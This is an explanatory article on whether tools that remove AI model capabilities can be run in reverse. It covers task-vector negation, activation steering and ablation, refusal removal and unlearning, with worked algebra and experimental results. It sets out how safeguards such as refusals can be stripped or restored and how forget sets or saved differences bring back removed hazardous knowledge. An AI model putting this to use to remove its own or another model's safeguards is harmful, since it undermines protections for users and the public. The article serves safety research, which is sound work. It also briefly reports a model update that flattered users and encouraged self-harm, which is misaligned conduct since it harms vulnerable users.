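# Whether Tools That Remove AI Model Capabilities Can Be Run in Reverse

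## How capabilities are removed, and what reversing the removal could mean

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it stops showing a particular ability or behaviour. A developer may want a chatbot to lose detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, produce fewer insults, or forget a book that the developer had no licence to use. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending material would be the cleanest solution, but this usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers have developed methods, called removal tools, that alter the finished model instead. Most of these tools need or produce files, such as a table of weight changes or a collection of texts to forget. These files are artifacts of the removal.

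Several removal tools use simple operations that have an obvious opposite. If subtracting a file removes a capability, adding the file might restore it, perhaps making it stronger than before. Whether that happens depends on the tool and on what counts as restoring a capability.

### What there is to change in a model

A language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". During training, an algorithm measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay the same unless someone changes them.

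Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it turns a prompt into a response, so they differ from prompt to prompt. At each stage of the computation, called a layer, they form a long list, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. Many concepts and behaviours seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space, but some do not. The days of the week, for instance, form a circle.

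Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It can change every weight, or it can leave the original weights alone and put the changes into an adapter, a small add-on that users can attach, detach or permanently merge into the model. The most common kind of adapter, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), stores its changes in compressed form.

### Four families of removal tools

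Task-vector negation starts by training a model to show more of the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments. They then subtracted the original weights from the toxic model's weights to get a task vector. Subtracting this vector from the original weights cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction did not come from merely disturbing the weights. The method leaves the developer with the task vector, the edited checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and the toxic model, which should be handled with some care.

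Steering and ablation work on activations. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the usual way to find a direction for a behaviour, which is to average the activations on examples that elicit it and on examples that do not, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding this direction to the activations while the model runs strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Directional ablation instead deletes whatever part of each activation lies along the direction. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. Neither operation requires changing the weights, but developers can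 make an ablation permanent by editing them, which is known as weight orthogonalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into models' internal mechanisms, discuss steering as a safety application alongside knowledge editing and monitoring. The artifacts are the direction, which is a tiny file compared with the model, the examples used to find it, and an edited checkpoint if the developer made the change permanent.

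Unlearning by fine-tuning usually uses two collections of text: a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should still do well. The crudest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. In the GPT-2 comparison by Ilharco and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced toxic outputs to zero but left the model unable to predict normal text. Most later methods add a retain set because gradient ascent alone can badly damage a model in this way. Other versions train the model to answer "I don't know", or to produce activations close to noise on the forget set.

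The artifacts here are the unlearned checkpoint, the two collections of text and, where the developer trained one, an adapter. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that adapters may remain recoverable after they are withdrawn. The forget set is also a concern, because it gathers in one place the material that the developer considered worth removing, and anyone who has it can train a model on it in the ordinary, forward direction.

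Refusal removal targets chat models' trained tendency to decline harmful requests, using techniques from the other families, mostly ablation and fine-tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that ablating one direction effectively disabled this behaviour, and that adding the same direction made models refuse harmless instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without being the whole mechanism. Refusal removal produces a refusal direction, an adapter, or an edited checkpoint, which people often share under the label "abliterated".

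Refusal removal takes away a safeguard, so running it in reverse is protective. Han and Takahashi (2026) do this in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They extract a safety direction from a model with intact refusals, package it as a small detachable adapter, and attach it to fine-tuned relatives of that model whose safety may have eroded. They also report on the dual-use risk of publishing such adapters. The risk arises because a person who can add a direction can usually subtract it too.

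### Three meanings of reversal

Someone who claims to have reversed a removal may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Exact inversion means calculating the original values of the numbers the tool changed. If the calculation succeeds, it restores the old model entirely, including the removed capability at exactly its former strength. Some edits destroy the information this calculation needs, and we can determine which ones do by algebra, without experiments.

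A capability counts as restored if the model shows it again, by whatever route, even when the weights look nothing like the old ones. In one clear example, Glass and colleagues wrote refusal ablation into the weights of five models, and the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61%, which reversed 69% of the ablation's effect. Yet across their experiments, fine-tuning undid on average only 0.4% of the edits to the weights, so the models had learned to refuse again with the edits almost entirely in place. Not all further training restores a capability. When they trained the same edited models by reinforcement learning on other data, the refusal rate was still only 7%.

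Overshoot is the possibility that an artifact, applied in reverse, pushes the capability above its original level. For example, subtracting the toxicity task vector of Ilharco and colleagues from GPT-2 gives a model with 0.8% toxic outputs. Adding the vector at full strength to the original GPT-2 rebuilds the toxic model the vector was derived from, whose outputs were toxic 57% of the time, about twelve times the original rate. A file made to reduce a model's unwanted behaviour can therefore also raise that behaviour well above its original level.

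Overshoot looks different with refusals. Across eight fine-tuned relatives of one small Llama model, Han and Takahashi found that safety scores had dropped by about 4.9 points on average and that their adapter added about 8.5, so the patched models scored higher on safety than the original. The risk is that such a model will refuse harmless questions. This effect was small in the Llama models, but the trade-off between safety and answering harmless questions was sharper in a second family, Qwen.

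A hypothetical example shows the difference between exact inversion, restoration and overshoot. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 crossword clues, and a removal tool cuts this to 5. If someone adds the subtracted file back and recovers the old weights, the score returns to 40 and the inversion is exact. If someone instead fine-tunes the edited model on crosswords until it solves 38, that is restoration, which doesn't require access to the file. If someone adds the file at triple strength and the model solves 70, that is overshoot. Exact inversion always restores the capability, but a capability can be restored without exact inversion, as the refusal experiment showed. A model that overshoots has, by definition, not returned to its earlier state.

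### Suppressing a capability and never having had it

How much a reversal can restore depends on how much the removal left in place. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on unlearning, sorts methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, are meant to eliminate the knowledge from the weights. Suppression-intended methods, such as training a model to say "I don't know" or redirecting its activations, are meant to stop the model from showing knowledge that may remain. LoRA adapters belong in the second group whatever their training objective, because the original weights stay frozen and keep the knowledge they had.

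Gradient ascent is intended to remove knowledge from a model, but Ren and colleagues find no theory that guarantees it does so and no direct empirical evidence that it does. Their strongest evidence against removal comes from an experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Because these authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them beforehand. Researchers fine-tune a model on the invented facts, then test whether an unlearning method can make it forget some of them.

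The experiment compared activations for questions about three groups of authors: those the model should have forgotten, those it should have retained, and similar ones it had never seen. If unlearning had erased the facts, activations for the forgotten authors should have resembled those for the unknown ones. Instead, they formed their own cluster, far from both other groups, while activations for the unknown authors stayed close to those for the retained ones. This is hard to reconcile with deletion, and it suggests that gradient ascent had turned the forgotten material into a signal for acting ignorant. The facts were synthetic and recently taught, so the result may not carry over to knowledge from a model's main training, which may be harder to disentangle.

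Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for methods that guarantee a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. The exact form of this guarantee, which Xu and colleagues also define, requires unlearning and retraining to produce the same distribution of models, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Under this standard, gradient ascent counts as suppression of outputs. This is compatible with the systematisation's classification of gradient ascent as removal, because the systematisation groups methods by their aims and *Position* groups them by their guarantees.

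Under retraining equivalence, a model that refuses every question about the forget set can be further from the target than one that answers some, because a retrained model may still learn the same facts from elsewhere in its training data. A model can also forget too little. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model can no longer reproduce any of the company's solutions but keeps the general skill it gained from them, it has not unlearned the data.

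One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for a comparison. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers should then name the best available substitute or make a more modest claim. Another objection is that what remains in the weights doesn't matter if suppression reliably keeps the information out of the model's outputs. Ren and colleagues partly agree, and think suppression may be enough for many commercial uses. That seems right as long as users can only send the model text, but not if they can edit its weights.

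The choice of benchmark matters for the same reason. TOFU comes with a retrained reference model, but some later studies have left it out and counted any failure to answer as success. WMDP, the other dominant benchmark, consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with an unlearning method that lowers a model's score. WMDP has no retrained reference model, so it measures the suppression of a capability, as Yoon and colleagues point out. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but can't access it.

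Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple probes of the activations recovered what their method had removed. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites later, less favorable findings that unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

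*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that never learned hazardous material because developers filtered it out of the training data. These models resisted tampering more than ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training. They have no edit to undo and no suppressed capability to restore, but someone can still teach them the missing subject or put the information in a prompt. Successful fine-tuning therefore does not by itself prove that a model's knowledge was only suppressed. It is more informative to compare how fast the model learns the subject with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns it.

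### Why released weights make the question urgent

People who use a closed model through a company's website can only exchange text with it, so they cannot subtract a vector from its weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers a more limited way to change the weights. For closed models, Li and colleagues proposed that a company could serve an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists. The hazardous capability would still exist on the company's servers, protected by ordinary security.

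Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress that people can modify such models arbitrarily and use them without oversight, and that copies spread irreversibly. They contrast two releases by OpenAI. In 2025, the company returned its closed model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If a developer discovers after an open release that a capability removal can be reversed, it cannot recall the copies.

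The reversal is also easier to carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that malicious actors can remove safeguards much more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited research in which fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples reversed techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Most users will never attempt this, but Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

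One person can undo the removal of a capability for everyone, but restoring a safeguard depends on other people. Tse and colleagues note that fixes for open-weight models work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them, so if a developer publishes an adapter that restores lost refusals, it protects only the copies whose owners install it.

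## Which edits have an exact inverse

An edit has an exact inverse only if different starting points always lead to different results. Adding 3 to a number has an inverse, because only 4 can become 7, but multiplying by zero doesn't, because every number becomes 0. Removal tools include both kinds of operation, and the formula for each operation shows which kind it is. Even when an inverse exists, a person needs to know exactly what the edit was, such as that the number added was 3, so whether they can undo it also depends on which files they have.

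### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector, τ, is the difference that fine-tuning on the unwanted behaviour makes to the weights:

τ = fine-tuned − original

Negation subtracts a multiple of it:

edited = original − λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by checking performance on held-out data. Rearranging the equation gives

original = edited + λτ

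λτ = original − edited

so anyone with two of the three quantities (the original model, the edited model and the scaled difference) can calculate the third. Keeping τ secret achieves little if both versions of the model are public, since one subtraction recovers λτ.

Adding a larger multiple goes past the original:

edited + (λ + 1)τ = original + τ = fine-tuned

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to make fewer puns, and the model has only two weights, (5, 2). Fine-tuning on puns changes them to (7, 1), so the difference, τ, is (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, the edit subtracts 0.5τ from the original weights, which gives (4, 2.5). Adding 0.5τ to the edited model restores the original, (5, 2). Adding 1.5τ instead gives the fine-tuned model, (7, 1).

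A person who has τ but doesn't know λ is barely worse off than someone who has both. Adding multiples of τ moves the model along a straight line that contains both the original and the pun-trained model, so only one number is missing. They can look for it by trying values and counting the puns in each model's output.

The task vector τ therefore carries the capability, and subtracting it from the original model removes that capability. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) calls the intermediate model "reinforced" because the developer fine-tunes it on the forget set until it overfits. Someone who has τ and a public copy of the original can add them to get the reinforced model without using the edited model, as with the GPT-2 toxicity vector.

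In practice, the recovered weights may differ from the originals in the last digits, because computers store weights with limited precision. If the developer has trained the edited model further, changing its weights by δ, then adding λτ cancels the subtraction exactly and gives original + δ, but whether the capability returns depends on what the later training did. The vector added back must also be the one the developer subtracted. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) saves storage by compressing a collection of task vectors into fewer files and subtracting an approximate reconstruction. Adding the true τ to such a model would leave an error of λ times the difference between the true vector and the approximation.

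The same arithmetic applies to adapters. If a developer trains an unlearning adapter and merges it into the weights, anyone with the adapter file can subtract it back out.

### Adding a vector to activations

Additive steering shifts every activation by the same amount. If v is an activation, r the steering vector and α the strength, then

v′ = v + αr

v = v′ − αr

If two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (7, 4), adding (5, 0) to both gives (8, 4) and (12, 4). They are still 4 apart, and subtracting (5, 0) restores the original activations. The subtraction has to happen at the same point in the network as the addition, because later layers transform the activations in more complicated ways. Usually the subtraction is unnecessary, since steering doesn't change the weights and the user can stop adding the vector. A developer can make the shift permanent by adding αr to a layer's bias, the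 constant that the layer adds to its output. Subtracting αr from the bias then undoes the edit.

Steering is reversible because it adds the same vector to every activation, but this also makes it imprecise. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that additive steering ignores how much of the behaviour an activation already contains. A prompt that started closer to refusal stays closer to refusal, so the same steering strength can make the model refuse one prompt and answer another.

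### Deleting a direction from activations

Directional ablation removes this dependence on the prompt by removing the information. With r now scaled to length one, the formula is

v′ = v − r(rᵀv)

Here rᵀv is a single number, the distance that v extends along r. The operation subtracts that much of r from v, so the distance becomes zero whatever it was before. This is a projection, so doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

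Let r be (1, 0), the horizontal direction. Ablating r turns the activations (3, 4) and (7, 4) both into (0, 4). No formula can recover both originals from (0, 4), because a formula always gives the same output for the same input. From r we know that the missing part was horizontal, but not how large it was.

Someone could add back a constant, such as (5, 0), which would make both activations (5, 4). Each would then have a horizontal part of about the usual size, and if that direction drives a behaviour, the behaviour may well return. But the 4 units that separated the two prompts would still be gone. For refusal, that difference is the useful part, because a model should refuse some requests and answer others. Marshall and colleagues note that earlier work on the single refusal direction added it back after ablation, and that refusals reappeared. But the restored component is the same for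 every prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also tested adding the direction without ablating it first, and one model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removed values can sometimes be restored without inverting the edit. Suppose the two activations in the example had been (3, 4) and (7, 9). Ablation would turn them into (0, 4) and (0, 9), which still differ, so someone who had seen the originals could learn that a 4 goes with a 3 and a 9 with a 7. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and much of what a model represents about a prompt probably survives in the others, where training can use it.

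#### The affine account of refusal

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which makes sense if zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because typical activations can lie far from zero, and a model that isn't refusing may still have a sizeable component along the refusal direction. They treat the degree of refusal as an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant), whereas earlier methods left out the constant.

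Their method, affine concept editing, replaces the component along r with a chosen level:

v′ = v − (part of v along r) + (part of r⁻ along r) + αr

In this formula, r⁻ is the average activation on examples without the behaviour, r⁺ is the average on examples with it, and r is the unnormalised difference r⁺ − r⁻. Setting α to 0 puts every activation at the average level for non-refusal, and setting it to 1 puts them all at the average level for refusal. If the horizontal parts average 3 for answered prompts and 7 for refused ones, plain ablation moves them all to 0, while affine editing moves them all to 3 or all to 7, depending on α.

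Tests of affine editing on ten open-weight models reportedly gave more precise control of refusal than earlier methods, though it was still imperfect. Affine editing made the most difference in RWKV v5, which is a recurrent model, unlike the transformers behind most chatbots. Plain ablation made RWKV print stray digits and word fragments, while affine editing left its text coherent.

The affine account explains why adding back an arbitrary constant may fail to reverse ablation. The right constant depends on the model's typical activations. Neither ablation nor affine editing is invertible, because both discard the original component, even though affine editing then puts in a new one. With the right averages, someone can set refusal to a typical level, but that level will be the same whether the prompt asks for a recipe or a threat.

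### Writing the deletion into the weights

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by tables of numbers called matrices and adds the results to the running activations. If W is such a matrix and r has length one, weight orthogonalisation changes it to

W′ = W − r rᵀW

The edited matrix's output has no component along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows that making this edit to everything that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as ablating r while the model runs.

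The edit deletes rᵀW, a row of numbers that measure how strongly each input to the matrix pushes the output along r. Suppose r is (1, 0) and W has the rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). Then rᵀW is (2, 5), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). A matrix with the rows (9, −4) and (1, 3) would have produced the same W′, so someone who has only W′ and r can tell which row the edit zeroed but not what was in it.

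Knowing r adds almost nothing to what the edited checkpoint already shows. Every column of W′ is at right angles to r, and if the matrix had full rank before the edit (meaning that it could write in every direction), r is the only such direction. A person with just the edited weights can therefore often calculate r, but they still can't calculate the missing row.

Nobody can guess the lost information, but there are two easy ways to recover it. One is to use the original weights, which for an edited open-weight model are usually still available for download. The other is to add the saved difference, r rᵀW, to W′, which gives W. In the example, this difference has the rows (2, 5) and (0, 0). It takes little space to store because it is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough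 to store its rank-one difference.

All this assumes that the edit removes the whole component. Suppose the developer removes only a fraction s of it:

W′ = W − s r rᵀW

With s = 0.9, the row (2, 5) shrinks to (0.2, 0.5), and multiplying it by 10 restores it. In general, the inverse multiplies the part along r by 1/(1 − s), which exists for every value of s except 1, a full-strength deletion. When s is close to 1, so little of that part remains that rounding errors become a problem. At s = 2, the edit is a mirror reflection, and repeating it undoes it.

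A model's old outputs can sometimes be restored after a factual edit, which changes its answer to a particular question, such as who holds an office. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports restoring original outputs with high accuracy from the edited weights alone, without any information about the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single mask, which switches off selected weights, could reverse many different factual edits. It suggests that the edits make the model attend too strongly to the new fact, which overrides the old one without erasing it. Factual edits of this kind mostly add a strong signal to what was already there, so removing the signal can uncover the old answer. A projection leaves no such signal to remove. Both papers measure whether the old outputs return, which is restoration and not exact inversion.

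### Unlearning by further training

Gradient ascent changes the weights in many small steps. The gradient, written ∇ℓ, is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error ℓ fastest. Ordinary training moves against it. To unlearn a text, gradient ascent moves along it:

new weights = old weights + β∇ℓ(old weights)

The step size β is a small number. An exact reversal would subtract the gradient at the old weights, but someone who has only the new weights can calculate the gradient only at the new ones. Because the gradient depends on the weights, changing the plus to a minus does not exactly reverse the step.

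A model with one weight, w, and an error of w² has a gradient of 2w. If w starts at 1 and the step size β is 0.1, one step of gradient ascent raises w to 1.2, and one step of descent then lowers it by 0.24 to 0.96. Ten steps up and ten steps down end at about 0.66. Smaller steps bring w closer to its starting value. With β = 0.01, a hundred steps up and a hundred down end at about 0.96, even though w climbs higher in between. Each step up and back down misses its starting point by an amount roughly proportional to β² and to the curvature of the error function, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes.

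*Task Vector Descent* (2026) analyses the same effect in ordinary training. Each update changes the weights, which changes the gradients of the updates after it. Shrinking a finished task vector by some factor is therefore not equivalent to training with a step size smaller by that factor, because the smaller steps shrink these interactions by the square of the factor.

Gradient ascent doesn't destroy information as a projection does. In the example, only w = 1 satisfies w + 0.2w = 1.2, and for small enough steps the solution is always unique. In principle, someone could work backwards by solving an equation at each step. They would need the same texts in the same order, the same step sizes and any running averages the training algorithm kept. They would also have to solve for billions of weights without letting rounding errors build up. Someone who had the total weight difference could recover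 the original weights far more easily, because original = edited + difference however complicated the training was.

#### How negation relates to gradient ascent

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* that if fine-tuning consists of one update computed on the whole dataset with step size η, the task vector τ is exactly −η∇ℓ. Subtracting λτ then adds λη∇ℓ, which is a single step of gradient ascent. More passes over the data add a correction that grows with η² and depends on curvature. In tests on image classification, the gradients of the first five passes pointed in much the same direction as the first, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical directions). *Model Merging* (2026) also concludes that the first pass largely determines the task vector. Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and they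 acknowledge that it does not apply exactly to the more advanced algorithms people normally use.

Negation and gradient ascent are closely related, but negation left GPT-2 fluent while gradient ascent ruined it, because the two methods behave differently over many steps. In negation, the developer first fine-tunes the model, reducing an error that can't fall below zero, so the changes shrink as the model learns. The developer then reverses the total change once. Gradient ascent increases an error that has no upper limit. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges and takes this as a sign that it is less prone to excessive unlearning, although damage still builds up when a developer removes one thing after another.

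#### The RMU loss

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, trains the model to scramble its own activations on unwanted topics. The training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = average over forget text of ‖h − cu‖² + γ × average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the activation for a word or word fragment in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation for the same word or fragment in the original model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines u as a random direction of length one and c as a fixed number that sets how far along u the target lies. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, and γ is the weight of the second part. The loss is lower when forget-set activations are closer to the meaningless point cu and retain-set activations are closer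 to their original values.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the forget part into two terms. One measures how far the average activation is from cu, and the other how spread out the activations are. For the activations (3, 4) and (7, 4) and a target of (0, 10), the average squared distance is 65. The distance from their midpoint to the target contributes 61, and their spread around the midpoint contributes 4. Training pushes both terms towards zero, so RMU is meant to send every forget-set activation to a single point. The paper's example is a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents reach cu, the later layers can't distinguish them and have to answer questions about either parent's job in the same way.

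The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, set its target by adding a vector to each original activation. The vector represented the difference between a novice and an expert. The model learns to apply this additive steering to itself, and if the vector is fixed, the steering preserves the differences between inputs. RMU's target is many-to-one, like a projection, but it discards every dimension rather than only some.

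However, the collapse is only a target, and it applies to activations on certain text. The weights change by a finite amount and may still hold most of what they encoded before. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) observes that RMU's training signal for each activation is proportional to h − cu, which lies largely along the principal directions, those in which activations vary most. It argues that later training can easily reverse changes in these directions.

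Flipping the sign of the RMU loss wouldn't undo the edit. An activation that has fully reached cu would get no push, because the gradient there is zero. An activation only partway there would be pushed away from cu, but nothing in the loss would stop it at its old position. Flipping the whole loss would also reverse the retain part, rewarding damage to everything the developer wanted to keep.

#### The forget set as training data

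A simpler way to restore the capability is to train the model on the forget set in the normal way. This doesn't retrace the unlearning steps, but it doesn't need to. Unlearning raised the model's error on these texts, and training lowers it again, perhaps with weights quite different from the original ones.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse a simple case, a trained linear classifier that is approximately a weighted sum of its training examples. One gradient ascent step of the right size subtracts a single example's contribution, and they prove that the result is close to what retraining without that example would give. Anyone who has the example, its label and its weight in the sum can reverse the step by adding the contribution back.

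Melamed and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for two-layer networks. Both proofs require the training examples to be nearly at right angles, so that removing one hardly affects the rest. Texts about the same subject overlap much more, and the paper leaves deeper networks to future work. The result therefore supports the idea that the forget data gives a direction back towards what the model lost, but it provides little evidence of how fast a large language model would relearn it.

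Developers of unlearning methods have encountered relearning in their own work. Li and colleagues collected retain sets on biology and computing that were close in subject to their forget sets, but their method worked better with general encyclopaedia text, which was less likely to reteach the model the removed material. The forget set itself is more likely to do so. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that training on a handful of its texts brought an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions to within about two percentage points of the original.

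### What the theorems on addition and negation prove

Adding λτ to the edited model gives the original, and this holds for any model without needing a theorem. Theorems become useful when someone adds a task vector to a different model or wants to know how a subtraction affects other abilities, because then the behaviour can't be read from the weights alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, study a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. The model learns to sort inputs into two classes. Each task has a characteristic pattern, and the correct class depends on whether an input contains more copies of the pattern or of its opposite. They fine-tune the model separately on two tasks and combine the results:

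merged = starting model + τ₁ + λτ₂

The outcome depends on the correlation ρ between the two patterns, which is positive for tasks that help each other, zero for unrelated tasks and negative for contradictory ones. By the theorem on addition, the merged model performs both tasks well if ρ is zero or positive and λ is at least slightly more than 1 − ρ, though the error on the first task may grow with λ. If ρ is 0.6, a little over 0.4 of the second vector is enough. By analogy, a model that already has a related skill might need less of a task vector to gain the unwanted one, but the theorem covers only this small network. A rank-one approximation of the vectors provably preserves these guarantees, so in this setting a much smaller file would carry the capability nearly as well.

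The theorem on negation shows that subtracting an unrelated task vector does little harm, but it doesn't show that subtraction removes an ability the model had before. For unrelated tasks, the theorem guarantees that the merged model is good at the first task and bad at the second for any λ of zero or below, including λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted. The starting model in the proof has random weights and never learned the second task, so it counts as having unlearned that task from the outset.

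Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested an image model that decides whether coloured handwritten digits are odd or even. They varied how colour related to the answer in each task and chose the best λ for unlearning. When the tasks were unrelated, accuracy on the second task fell to 50%, the level of guessing, while accuracy on the first stayed at 95%. When the tasks were aligned, no λ worked. The best choice was 0, and accuracy on the second task was still 91%. When the tasks were contradictory, accuracy fell to 5%.

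That last figure shows the least thorough forgetting of the three, although it appears to show the most. If a model answers two-choice questions wrong 95% of the time, reversing its answers makes them right 95% of the time. Accuracy at chance is therefore better evidence than accuracy far below chance that the information is gone, or at least out of reach.

Zeng and colleagues prove bounds that apply to more kinds of network. They assume that fine-tuning has reached a point where the gradient is zero, that the squared length of every task vector is at most a constant C, and that the curvature of the error function nearby is at most a constant L. For addition, they also assume that the mixture's coefficients are not negative and sum to one. Under these conditions, adding a mixture of task vectors produces a model whose error on each task is at most LC(1 + ε) higher than that of the model fine-tuned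 for that task, where ε measures how much the task vectors overlap. Subtracting one task vector raises the error on any other task by at most LC(3/2 + ε).

The negation result covers only the tasks that the developer wants to keep, so neither bound measures how well the model forgets the target. The addition result doesn't prove that adding a vector helps, because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the original model already satisfies a bound of LC with nothing added. The theorems give reasons to expect that task vectors won't severely damage a model when they are short and overlap little, but it takes experiments to find out how strong a capability is after someone reverses its removal.

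### What each combination of files gives

The table covers what a person can calculate by adding, subtracting and multiplying the numbers in the files, without training a model or testing its behaviour. It ignores rounding errors and assumes that nobody has changed the model since the edit.

| What someone holds | What arithmetic alone gives them |
|---|---|
| The original weights | The capability at its former strength, with no need to invert anything |
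| The original and edited weights | The exact difference between them, whatever method produced it |
| The edited weights and the scaled task vector λτ | The original weights |
| The edited weights and τ, but not λ | A line of models that includes the original and the model fine-tuned on the unwanted behaviour |
| The original weights and τ | The model fine-tuned on the unwanted behaviour |
| A model with a merged unlearning adapter, and the adapter | The original weights |
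| Steered activations, the steering vector and its strength | The original activations |
| Ablated activations and the direction r | A constant push along r, identical for every prompt |
| Fully orthogonalised weights and r | No more of the original weights than the edited file already contains |
| Partly orthogonalised weights, r and the fraction removed | The original weights |
| Fully orthogonalised weights and the saved difference r rᵀW | The original weights |
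| An unlearned checkpoint and the forget set | No practical exact inverse, but material for retraining |
| An unlearned checkpoint and the total weight difference | The original weights |

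## Experiments that apply the same artifact in both directions

Adding a file back returns the old weights as a matter of arithmetic, but researchers need experiments to learn how a model behaves when someone changes the sign or strength of an edit. Few researchers have set out to test reversal itself. More often, they use the same vector to strengthen a behaviour in one experiment and weaken it in another, and comparing the results shows how well the vector works in each direction.

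### Task vectors for toxicity and image recognition

Adding Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity vector to GPT-2 raised the model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, and subtracting the same vector lowered it to 0.8%. Neither change affected general fluency much. The model's perplexity on encyclopaedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from 16.4 to 16.6 after addition and to 16.9 after subtraction. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs less than subtraction did, to 1.8%, and raised perplexity more, to 17.2.

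The researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction but not of the addition, so the two interventions were not equal and opposite. A rate of 4.8% can also rise much further than it can fall.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing a skill. Ilharco and colleagues took three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, and fine-tuned them on eight tasks, including recognising satellite imagery and classifying traffic signs. For each task they tested the fine-tuned model, which is the original plus the task vector, and the original with the vector subtracted. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test that the edits were not meant to affect. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

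| CLIP version | Target tasks, original | Target, vector added | Target, vector subtracted | Control task, original | Control, vector added | Control, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3 | 90.2 | 24.0 | 63.4 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 92.5 | 21.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.8 | 94.0 | 19.0 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

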